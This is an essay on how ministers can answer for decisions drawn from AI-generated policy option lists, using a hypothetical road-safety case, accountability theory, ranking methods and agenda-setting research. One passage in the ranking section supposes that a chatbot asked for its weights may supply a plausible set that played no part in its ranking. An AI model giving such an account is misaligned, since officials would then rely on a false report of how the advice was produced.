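# Accountability for Public Decisions Made from AI-Generated Policy Options

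## What it means to answer for a choice among machine-made options

Policy options are the alternatives that a government weighs before it acts. Civil servants, with help from outside experts, have long found these options, dropped the ones that look unworkable and written up the rest. The option set is the group of alternatives that reaches the person or body with legal authority to choose. Some civil servants now do part of this work with artificial intelligence, usually a chatbot that runs on a language model (software that composes text in reply to a written request). A minister still has the legal authority, makes the decision and has to answer for it, but it is not obvious what answering for it means when a machine generated the alternatives.

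Nobody has a good count of how often this happens. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group in Germany and Switzerland, found many official registers and strategies but little about what officials type into chatbots in its preliminary study, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. The study reports that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot, giving it loose thoughts and asking it to structure them and add two or three ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Filgueiras (2025) sees such habits as changing how governments produce the knowledge behind policy, but denies that governments are handing policy itself over to machines.

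### A ministry, a list and a missing speed limit

Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI system how to cut deaths on rural roads. It receives a short list of the few options that survived filtering: speed cameras, junction redesign, resurfacing and driver education. Cameras are listed first, and a lower speed limit is not on the list. The minister chooses cameras.

In this example, a lower speed limit might have saved more lives than cameras, or drivers might have ignored it. It is also unclear why the options didn't include it. The ministry's request may have ruled it out, the system's sources may have contained little about it, or a filter may have dropped it. None of the four options is bad, and every sentence written beside them may be true. If something went wrong, it is that the minister never considered a lower limit as a fifth option, though most drivers could have suggested it.

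### Bovens's definition

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like in a government, from openness to low costs and good manners. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, thought this broad sense made it very hard to establish whether an official was accountable. He was writing about the European Union, but his narrower definition fits any public body. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For him, a relationship that lacks any of these conditions is not accountability.

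The account usually has three stages. First the actor informs the forum, giving reasons as well as facts if there has been a failure. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate, and finally it passes judgment. In the road case, the minister tells parliament that she chose cameras and why, a committee questions her about it, and members approve or condemn what she did.

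The process can fail at the first stage. When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's prompts from his ministry under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. That reply may be defensible on some reading of "function", but it leaves an outsider with nothing to question him about.

Writers disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, separates being held to account from providing information without any commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen often lack any power to punish but still obtain redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The forum that judges can also be separate from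 the body that acts, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Several respectable practices do not count as accountability under this definition. Publishing the transport ministry's whole exchange with the system would be transparency, which would help a forum but would not by itself require anyone to justify the decision to it. Consulting drivers before the decision would be participation. A rule on how officials may use chatbots would be a form of control, and it would become part of an accountability relationship only once someone had to explain to a forum whether they had followed it.

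Accountability in this sense concerns past decisions, but expecting it also affects how people decide. A minister who expects a committee to ask what else she considered has a reason to ask her officials the same question first.

### Causing, blaming and owing damages

A fatal crash on a rural bend may be caused by speed, ice or a tired driver. The minister's choice of cameras is at most a remote cause, but she is still accountable for it. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the person at the top takes full responsibility towards the outside world for the work of everyone below, including work she never saw. His example is ministerial responsibility in Westminster systems. The AI system may have done more than any single person to keep the lower limit off the list, but it still cannot be the accountable actor. Bovens defines an actor as an individual or an organisation, and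 a parliament cannot place software under a duty to justify itself or make it face consequences.

A forum may hear an account without assigning blame. Parliament could hear the whole story and decide that the minister had acted sensibly on the information she had. Bovens sees a difficulty with hierarchical accountability here, because a penalty for the person at the top may bear little relation to what she contributed. So it can be right to require the minister to explain the decision even when it would be wrong to punish her. Arguments about AI advice go wrong when they assume that she should be punished because she has to explain the decision, or that she need not explain it because she was not at fault.

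Legal liability is narrower still, and English road cases show how far it can differ from accountability. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* a driver was severely injured when she collided with a bus on the crest of a hill. As Litigation Letter's *No duty to paint warnings on road* reported, she sued the highway authority for failing to replace an obliterated "slow" marking, won at trial and lost by a majority in the Court of Appeal. She relied partly on a statute that requires each local authority to carry out a programme of road-safety measures and take the steps it thinks appropriate to prevent accidents. According to i-law, a legal information service, nobody in the case suggested that an individual could sue directly for breach of such general duties. She argued instead that the statute created a parallel duty of care.

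The claim also failed in 2004 in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The case note *Statutory Duty Not Extended by Common Law* quotes Lord Hoffmann, who found it difficult to imagine a duty of care resting simply on an authority's failure, "however irrational", to provide a benefit it had the power to provide. Negligence law generally imposes liability for making matters worse and not for failing to confer a benefit, with some exceptions. The UK Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a road death in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). UK Human Rights Blog's *Police not liable for failing to protect someone from injury* (2024) says the rule covers public authorities and private individuals alike.

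Leaving a speed limit where it is looks like a failure to confer a benefit. If the invented ministry were English, a bereaved family that sued it for negligence would therefore probably lose, and would probably lose even if the omission had been foolish. Parliament could still call the minister in the next morning. (Courts can also review whether a public decision was lawful, which is a separate question from whether anyone is owed damages.)

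### Why a policy choice is harder to answer for

Governments also use automated systems to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Answering for such a decision can be difficult, but it concerns one person, who usually knows about it, and a reviewer can check the file against the rules to determine whether the decision was right.

The choice of cameras has hardly any of this. It affects everyone who drives on, walks along or lives beside a rural road. If a lower limit would have prevented some deaths, nobody can say afterwards which ones, so no claimant can know that the missing option would have made a difference in her case.

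There is also no agreed answer to compare the choice with. A lower speed limit makes journeys longer, cameras cost money and some drivers resent them, and two people who accept every figure in the briefing can still rank the measures differently. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, acknowledged the same difficulty in far graver decisions. In the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025), she wrote that, whatever politicians decided, there was "often no right answer or good outcome". She still judged the response "too little, too late". The lack of a right answer did not prevent the inquiry from judging, but it does change what a forum can usefully ask. Bovens mentions a distinction between accountability for the product, which is the content of what an actor did, and accountability for the procedure by which the actor got there. Where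 reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the product, accountability depends more on the procedure, including how the options came to be on the list.

The remaining difference is that the possible error in the road case is an absence, which the ordinary way of checking a machine's work will not find. An official can verify every claim about cameras and resurfacing, correct two of them, and send up an accurate list that still has no speed limit on it. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance commonly warns about false statements and about bias, mostly understood as discrimination against particular groups or views. AlgorithmWatch itself worried about answers that are accurate but skewed. It also cites work on policy evaluation that describes errors of omission, where people fail to notice a problem or to look for alternatives because they assume the automated system must be right.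 Omission is the error to fear most in an option set, because somebody can at least object to a bad option that is on the list.

### What the minister can explain, and to whom

Parliament is the obvious forum for holding the minister to account. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and those who receive power answer to those who delegated it. The officials who queried the system answer to the minister, and she answers to parliament.

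Bovens lists at least four other kinds of forum. A court would ask whether she acted lawfully. An audit office might ask whether the cameras were worth the money, or how the ministry arrived at them. Engineers in the ministry may have to answer to a professional body for the advice they passed on. Road-safety charities and victims' groups can also demand an account. Bovens leaves open how far such groups count as full forums, since they often have no means of judging or sanctioning anyone. Each forum applies its own criteria, so an account that satisfies the auditor may not satisfy the charity.

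The minister can explain why she preferred cameras to resurfacing. She can describe the costs she considered, the deaths she hoped to prevent, and her reasons for trusting her ministry's work. If someone asks why she didn't choose a lower speed limit, she can say only that nobody showed her that option.

Ministers gave much the same answer long before chatbots, and forums have had to decide how much weight to give it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, which summarises its first report, on preparedness, found that ministers did not receive a broad enough range of scientific advice. The full report, as The Independent quotes it, makes the same criticism of policy options. The Inquiry also found that ministers often failed to challenge the advice they did get, and that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing opinions and fell into groupthink. The Institute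 for Government, a think tank, observed in relation to the second report that the team supporting ministers had been closed to external voices, so decisions became law with little challenge. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* highlighted the finding that ministers had not adequately considered the effect on older and disabled people and some ethnic minorities, although the harm was foreseeable.

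So a narrow list counted against the people who supplied it without excusing those who accepted it. By that standard, a forum could fairly expect the transport minister to have asked about a lower speed limit, which is one of the most foreseeable road safety options. The complaint against her would be much weaker if the missing measure were an obscure change to road markings that only a specialist would know. This expectation must have a limit, because every list leaves something out and no minister can ask about every omission.

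The comparison with the pandemic also fails in one respect, because the Inquiry was dealing with human advisers, and a forum can ask an adviser why he kept quiet. If an official had crossed out the lower limit, he could give his reasons. In the invented case, it is possible that no person considered and rejected the measure, in which case nobody has reasons to give. Bovens wrote of organisations whose conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", by which he meant practices that outlive the people who began them. An option that drops out inside a machine is even harder to trace to a person.

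How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of accountability, and Bovens distinguishes three. The first is democratic control. Parliament steers policy through the minister, and does so less well if she cannot say what the alternatives were. The second is preventing abuse of power. Here, an official who wants cameras might word the request so that cameras come first, then rely on the minister to sign off on the result. The third is learning. A ministry that never discovers the missing speed limit will word its next request the same way. For learning, the minister's personal fault hardly matters, and a forum could be useful without blaming her.

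Bovens's wording still raises a difficulty, because it requires actors to explain and justify their own conduct. Choosing cameras was the minister's conduct, and so was accepting the list without asking what other options there might be. The make-up of the list is harder to describe as something she did, since she chose freely among the four options but had no part in deciding that there would be four. AlgorithmWatch tentatively proposes that officials treat any AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make. This is sensible advice for whoever reads the draft first, but the list no longer looked like a draft by the time it reached the minister.

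## How a system generates and ranks policy options

The transport minister's list passed through several stages before it reached her. Someone stated the problem, and software retrieved evidence and turned it into a long list of possible measures. Software or officials then filtered the list, scored what remained, ranked it and wrote it up. A chatbot can do all of this in a single reply, but nobody can then inspect each stage separately. Tools built for policy work separate the stages more, which makes it easier to see who made the value judgement at each one.

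Policy Atlas is one such tool. Nesta, the British research and innovation foundation that built it, has described in some detail how it works. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, roughly 100 people across UK government departments had piloted it by September 2026, and it had supported more than 1,000 searches. The evidence search is live, but the side-by-side comparison of options is not yet available, so research prototypes are a better guide to the later stages.

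### Stating the problem

An official types in a problem, and the first stage turns it into a question that a computer can search. The question "How can we cut deaths on rural roads?" leaves every measure open, but adding "without lengthening journeys" rules out a lower speed limit. An official who adds those words makes a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

The software also helps define the problem. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version in which the user enters a query, such as how to finance heat pumps, and a language model suggests narrower or related sub-questions. The user can accept some, write others or ignore them all. An official in a hurry will probably accept the model's suggestions.

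The user also chooses the sources, period and places to search, and can add rules about which methods or outcomes a document must cover. Together with the question, these settings define the search scope, the limits within which the system looks for options. Even a setting that looks routine can carry a value judgement. If the official asks only for studies that count deaths, the search will miss research on serious injuries, or on people who have stopped cycling because the road frightens them.

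### Retrieving evidence

The system then uses the question and its settings to search one or more databases for documents. Policy Atlas searches OpenAlex, which indexes more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents from governments and institutions around the world. Nesta prefers these to the open web because it considers them more reliable. This preference is sensible, but it also means that a developer decides whose knowledge the system draws on. For example, a county engineer's notes on a dangerous bend in a road are unlikely to be in either database.

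Officials can narrow the search further for reasons unrelated to roads. *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025), a blog post from the UK's trade department, describes a prototype in which the user enters a research question and can choose a date range or a preference for open-access papers. A language model then suggests themes and recommends which papers to examine more closely. An official who asks for open-access papers may never learn about good research behind a paywall.

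Few figures exist for how much these searches miss. Evidence TAP, a Cambridge project that builds continuously updated databases of research, reports that its software found 97% of the relevant studies that people had found in a large manual review, a measure known as recall. That is the project's own figure, and the project began in conservation, so recall may differ for research on roads. NIHR, which funds health research in Britain, reports in *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) that some studies found an AI review tool called Elicit useful for exploring a topic and as a second reviewer, but that it is unclear whether the tool can fully replace reviews led by people. Even a search with perfect recall would miss everything that the official's settings had excluded, because recall measures only what a search finds within its scope.

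### Generating and filtering the list

Policy Atlas builds a long list from the documents. A language model screens them for relevance and extracts the problems they discuss, the measures they propose or test, and the outcomes they report. The tool then groups similar measures into themes. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that departmental teams often begin with a narrow set of familiar options, shaped by domestic precedent and by the organisations they already know. It quotes a Treasury economist who said the tool could be useful very early on, for getting "a long list of potential options". The tool could well fix the fault in the minister's list, because a search across several countries would very probably turn up lower speed limits.

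Grouping the measures sounds like clerical work, but it can decide what the options are. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, put 63 United Nations documents about AI through four kinds of analysis:

- Five experts read the documents by hand and set the standard for depth.
- A statistical model looked for words that tend to occur together, and produced 14 rough topics with no quotations to support them.
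- A customised version of GPT-4, which followed a written protocol, returned 713 short labels, each tied to a quotation, and the researchers built 12 themes from them.
- A script sent each document to a model separately and returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes reduced to nine.

All four approaches found the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but the experts noticed unstated assumptions and relationships that the 2024 models missed. Newer models may do better at that. The researchers also had to write the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine, and Turobov and Coyle observe that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist." Somebody would still have to write them even with a better model.

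They were sorting themes rather than policy options, but the same point applies to policy options. Suppose a developer's merging rule groups speed cameras, roadside checks and lower speed limits under "speed enforcement", and the system uses cameras as the group's example. The lower limit then disappears from the options, although no one rejected it.

Other systems write options without starting from documents. A plain chatbot composes them from its training and the user's request, so the list reflects any leanings the model has. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a more elaborate method in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The prompt gives a language model a set of objectives, limits on resources and descriptions of imaginary stakeholders. The model drafts a policy, reviews it from each stakeholder's point of view and suggests improvements. It keeps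 the improvements that better satisfy the requirements overall, redrafts the policy and repeats the process.

RAND tried this method on a strategy for reducing violent crime and found the draft much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than the one it got by simply asking for a strategy. The pilot was very small, and RAND recommends such drafts only for starting a discussion among people. RAND's accompanying paper, *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), describes the outputs as approximately optimised, but this is true only relative to what the prompt contains. The prompt writer decides who the stakeholders are and what they care about. If the road example included a haulier and a commuter but nobody who walks to school, the model would refine the policy for drivers. The method also improves a draft in small steps, so it may never produce an entirely different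 kind of measure.

Filtering then cuts the long list to a short one. A filter sets a minimum score, and an option that falls below it is removed however well it does on other criteria. For example, a rule that drops any measure scoring below 3 out of 10 on public acceptance would keep an unpopular camera scheme that scored exactly 3, but could remove a lower speed limit before anyone had considered how many lives it might save.

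Legality is a common filter, but an awkward one for governments, because a ministry can sometimes get the law changed. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) compared measures against harms that generative AI might do through the media. The four researchers estimated what each measure would cost, and gave the worst cost score to any measure that at least one of them judged legally or technically infeasible. These included legal action by the government against news organisations that spread fake news. The study set its scenarios in the United States, where that judgement may well be right. But a filter that drops whatever current law forbids will remove some of the options that only a government has.

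### Scoring what remains

The scoring stage takes the short list and a set of criteria and produces a table of numbers. Policy Atlas at first had a language model award stars for the strength of the evidence. According to its *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, the ratings were inconsistent and users could not always tell where they came from. The developers therefore limited the model to assigning each document to a category based on its title and abstract, and fixed rules now turn the category into a score. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, score highest and expert opinion scores lowest. Causal studies with small samples lose points. A group of similar measures takes the highest qualifying score among its documents, but that score is capped if, for example, the group rests on a single study.

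This is an improvement because users can look up the rules and object to them. It also moves much of the value judgement from the model to the developers, who concede that their hierarchy reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview". They suggest that in adult social care, a small study of how people experienced a service may be what an official needs, and penalising it for its size may be unfair. The developers tested the sorting step on 90 documents that people had labelled. This test can show whether the model puts documents in the right categories, but not whether the categories are ranked in the right order.

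Stars for evidence are also easy to misread. A rigorous review that finds a measure useless still counts as strong evidence, and a promising measure that nobody has tried cannot earn many stars. The early version of Policy Atlas had a separate five-point scale for predicted impact, but Nesta described it as running from speculative claims to strong causal evidence, so it too seems to have measured the strength of evidence. A minister who wants to know how many deaths a measure would prevent needs a separate estimate of that.

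In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, score 13 local climate policies, including green roofs and congestion charges, on 11 criteria. Two criteria concerned climate (cutting emissions and adapting to warming) and nine concerned quality of life, from health to aesthetics. For each policy and criterion, they gave the model a short description of both and asked it for a rating from 1 to 10.

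The researchers chose the policies and defined the criteria, and GPT-4 assigned the scores. One criterion, "moral considerations", combined several kinds of moral concern into a single score. GPT-4 gave the electrification of municipal vehicles 10 out of 10 on this criterion, while the people the researchers asked to score the same policies gave it 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. There is no factual source to show which score is correct, because each is a value judgement.

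### Turning scores into a ranking

A table of scores does not put the options in order. Someone has to decide how much each criterion matters, and the simplest way to apply that decision is a weighted sum:

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(a)

Here V(a) is the total for option a, sᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight.

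Suppose the transport ministry's system scores its four options out of 10 for lives saved, cost and public acceptance. Cheaper measures get higher cost scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, cameras get 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.5. The table gives the other totals and the totals under two more sets of weights.

| Option | Lives saved | Cost | Public acceptance | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Equal weights |
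| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed cameras | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Junction redesign | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Resurfacing | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.25 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Driver education | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The first set of weights puts cameras ahead of junctions by a quarter of a point, while the second puts junctions first and cameras last, although the scores are the same. Cameras score one point higher than junctions on lives saved and four higher on cost, but five lower on public acceptance, so the result depends heavily on how much acceptance counts. A point for lives saved is worth two points for acceptance under the first set and one under the second. Either weighting is defensible, but the choice is political, and if the minister did not make it, an official, a prompt writer or a supplier made it for her.

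Giving every criterion equal weight is still a choice, and here it ranks driver education first even though that option scores 2 out of 10 for saving lives. A weighted sum allows this because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Bina and colleagues point out that the scores in a table do not have to be added up this way, though people often assume they do.

Their own ranking used a different method, TOPSIS, which ranks options higher the closer they are to an imaginary best policy and the further they are from an imaginary worst one. TOPSIS still needs weights, and they weighted all 11 criteria equally. Nine of the criteria were about quality of life, so the two climate criteria had less than a fifth of the weight, although the study was about climate policy. With the same GPT-4 scores, electrifying municipal vehicles ranked second of the 13 policies on the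 climate criteria alone, ninth on the quality-of-life criteria alone, and seventh on all 11.

The researchers compared GPT-4's ranking with the human ranking on the 11 policies that both covered. The same four policies came top in both, but the rankings differed lower down. For example, the human assessors placed food rescue programmes fifth, while GPT-4 placed them tenth. The researchers conclude that the model's scores are good enough to start a deliberation. The comparison can hardly support a stronger conclusion, because the assessors were mostly students on the research team, informed but not expert, and they scored only the quality-of-life criteria.

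Barnett and colleagues made the choice of weights the point of their study. Members of the public suggested and rated the measures, and the researchers supplied the costs. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a given set of measures were in force, and a model aligned with the public's ratings judged how far the harm had shrunk. The total for a set of measures was

F = αM − βC + γD

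where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C the cost, D the public's rating, and α, β and γ the weights. With 31 possible measures against political manipulation there are more than two billion sets, too many to test, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the better sets it has found. Equal weights produced a few cheap and popular measures. More weight on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. A minister who saw both lists would at least know that the weights mattered.

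A chatbot asked for the five best options in order may give no weights. It can rank the options without calculating weighted scores, and if an official later asks for the weights, it may give a plausible set that played no part in the ranking.

Military planners already divide their work into similar stages. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) list four: mission analysis, development of possible courses of action, analysis of each by wargaming and other simulations, and the commander's decision. They propose an AI system to support all four. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. They warn that the framing of the options may undermine a commander's judgement, and that such systems may worsen automation bias, the tendency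 to rely too much on a machine's output. An early mistake can spoil every later stage, because the plans depend on what the system expects the enemy to do. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the quality of the rankings because, according to Park and colleagues, few technical details or evaluations are public.

### Presenting the result

The last stage turns the ranked table into a briefing for the minister. In the road case, the briefing lists cameras first, though they led by only a quarter of a point. The supplier who wrote the template may have designed the page, or the official who pasted the output into a submission. Whoever designs it decides whether the minister sees the scores, the weights and the measures that nearly made the list.

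The officials whom Policy Atlas and Kanders interviewed wanted an organised set of options showing the design of each measure, the strength of its evidence, its costs and risks, and whether it would work in Britain. People with experience of the prime minister's office also wanted material that could go straight into a briefing. A page like that would give a minister plenty to ask about, but it would look finished however many assumptions lay behind it.

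By the time of that report, 40 people at the UK health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office had tried Policy Atlas in pilots on live questions. A principal research officer at the health department said it had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request about the policies other jurisdictions use, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Policy Atlas and Kanders conclude that the tool speeds up finding and organising evidence and leaves the judgement to people.

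That is one user's impression, which the tool's developers chose to report, and the user was a researcher whose job is to weigh evidence. Other readers may behave differently. In earlier interviews, a former special adviser told Nesta that a user would want the answer quickly, without having to open the source. Someone who works that way could save more time than the researcher did by not weighing the evidence.

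## How the choice of options steers the decision

A minister can choose freely from a list of options and still make the decision that whoever wrote the list wanted. Political scientists call control over what comes up for decision "agenda power", and they were studying it long before chatbots existed.

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, contrasted politics with a college debate, in which the two teams agree on the question beforehand. Politicians rarely agree on it, because whoever settles the question has already gained a great deal. "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power," he told the American Political Science Association. A society has far more potential conflicts than it can pursue, and the alternatives on offer determine which of them takes place. In the road example, a choice between cameras and junctions leads to an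 argument about engineering and money. Adding a lower speed limit to the list also creates an argument between people who drive through villages and people who live in them. Schattschneider presented this as a way of looking at politics and admitted that it could not be proved.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A ministry would be doing this if it had an unwritten rule that nothing unpopular with drivers goes to the minister. Anyone who studied only the minister's decisions would miss it.

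Bachrach and Baratz define power narrowly, though. One person has power over another only if the two want different things and the second gives way for fear of what the first would otherwise do. Nobody threatened the transport minister, so by this definition whoever drew up her list had no power over her. They also note that influence can run the other way, because people often ask only for what they expect to get. An official who leaves out the lower limit because he thinks the minister would refuse it is following what he takes to be her wishes.

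In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam objected that the concept was suggestive but confused, and that the ordinary study of decisions could supply everything it required. He has a point, because a missing option looks the same whether someone hid it, someone left it out after guessing what the minister wanted, or a filter dropped it unnoticed. The concept also provides no measure of how far an omission can move a decision. Economists have a more exact model for that.

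### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a model motivated by school budgets. In the model, a board proposes a level of spending, and local voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the board cannot change. The board knows the voters' preferences, wants to spend as much as it can, and faces no rival proposals.

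The model is easiest to work with one minister in place of the voters. Suppose she would ideally spend 50 on road safety and dislikes every step away from 50 equally, in either direction. Her satisfaction with spending x is then

U(x) = −|x − 50|

Spending is now 20, which is 30 below the minister's ideal of 50, so she will accept any offer from 20 to 80. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes, and note that nothing important depends on this.) The proposer would ideally spend 90, and so offers 80. The minister accepts but is exactly as satisfied as she was at 20, so the whole gain from the change goes to the proposer.

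The offer depends heavily on what happens if she refuses:

| Spending if she refuses | Offers she would accept | What the proposer offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 (no change) |

When the fallback is between 0 and 50, the worse it is for the minister, the more spending the proposer gets, up to his own ideal of 90. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more spending voters will approve for its replacement, even though in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. Similarly, a bad crash makes it harder for a transport minister to defend doing nothing, so she may accept a proposal she would have refused a month earlier.

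If someone else adds an option at 55, the minister takes it, because it is 5 away from her ideal and the offer of 80 is 30 away. The proposer cannot reply with a higher figure, because she will refuse anything above 55 while that option is available. The added option lowers spending by 25, although neither the minister's preferences nor the proposer's have changed. The proposer had been powerful because nobody else could add an option, which Romer and Rosenthal call a barrier to entry.

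Some evidence from Oregon suggests that this happens outside the model. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget request, the fallback was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The result matches the model's prediction, although two of the three researchers had built the model.

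A proposer who can make repeated offers may do even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the proposer tailors each new offer to the policy left in place by the last vote. Under a condition on preferences that holds for many kinds of policy, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though the legislators think ahead. This result depends on having several voters, because a different majority can approve each step. A minister deciding alone has more protection than a cabinet committee, because she can always keep refusing, so a series of offers should not leave her with a policy she likes less than the one she started with.

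Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the original model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". When the model is applied to ministers, its largest simplification is that the minister can say only yes or no. A real minister can send the paper back and ask for something cheaper. The minister in the model would do so at once if she could, because she knows that 55 is possible, but the transport minister did not know that anything was missing.

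### What the missing speed limit was worth

The scores from the road example show what an unnoticed gap can do. Under the first set of weights, which put half the weight on lives saved, cameras came first with 6.5. Suppose a lower speed limit would have scored 8 for lives saved, 9 for cost and 3 for acceptance. Its total is

0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.0

The lower limit saves as many lives as cameras, is just as unpopular and costs less. Cameras come first only because it is absent.

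Even a careful minister who asked her officials to try other weights would have learned nothing about the lower limit, because the table had no row for it. If included, it would have beaten cameras under any weights that gave cost more than zero, but it would not always have come first. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, it scores 6.2 and junction redesign still wins with 6.6. With equal weights, it ties with driver education on 6.7. The omission therefore changes the winner under one reasonable set of weights but not under another.

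The scores are also open to argument. If many drivers ignored the new limit, it would save fewer lives, and under the first set of weights it ranks below cameras once its score for lives saved falls below 7. Engineers and police officers could have usefully debated whether drivers would obey, but nobody had a reason to raise the question because the option was missing.

### Options that change how other options look

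The steering described so far works even if the minister makes no mistake and chooses what is best for her from the options she has. Experiments in psychology and marketing suggest that a list can also steer people by changing how they see the options on it.

Adding an option that hardly anyone will choose can steer a decision. In their 1992 paper *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people either six dollars or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered a second group the same choice plus a plainly worse pen. Only 2% took the worse pen, but the share choosing the elegant one rose to 46%. This is the decoy effect. A decoy is clearly worse than one option but not the other, so it gives people an easy reason to prefer the option that beats it.

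In the road case, mobile camera vans scoring 7, 6 and 3 could be a decoy. Fixed cameras score at least as well on every criterion, while junction redesign costs more. Adding the vans does not change the order of the other options under a weighted sum, which scores each option separately, but it might still influence the minister reading the table.

Whether the decoy effect appears depends on how the options are presented. In a long series of experiments reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin often found the effect when numbers described the options, but seldom when people saw pictures or tasted samples. This casts doubt on many claims about shoppers, but the effect may still influence ministers, who often see options as rows of numbers.

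The compromise effect, in which people favor a middle option, can occur even when no option is inferior. Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and they split evenly. When another group was also offered one at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, which was now in the middle. An official who wants a costly scheme approved can therefore put a costlier one beside it. Marketing researchers have reproduced this effect many times, though its size varies with the product and how they present the choice.

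The order of a list can affect what even experts read. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email economists a weekly list of new papers in an effectively random order, so a paper's position did not indicate its quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg et al., 2017) found that the first paper on the list was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. Because readers could open as many papers as they liked, the finding is more about attention than about choosing one option over another.

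A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who were donors unless they opted out. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found a substantial average effect, with wide differences between studies. A briefing creates a default when it states that officials will proceed with cameras unless the minister objects by Friday. The fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model works differently because voters compare its consequences with those of the offer and choose deliberately.

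Wording can change a choice even when the figures stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% chose the certain one. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples as part of a replication project, and found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

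These experiments mostly used students or volunteers with little at stake, whereas a minister has advisers, opponents and more time, so the percentages do not apply to ministers. The mechanisms could still plausibly affect anyone who reads a ranked table in a hurry, and a language model sets the order and wording of its list every time it answers, even when no one has asked it to persuade.

### An adviser that misreads the menu

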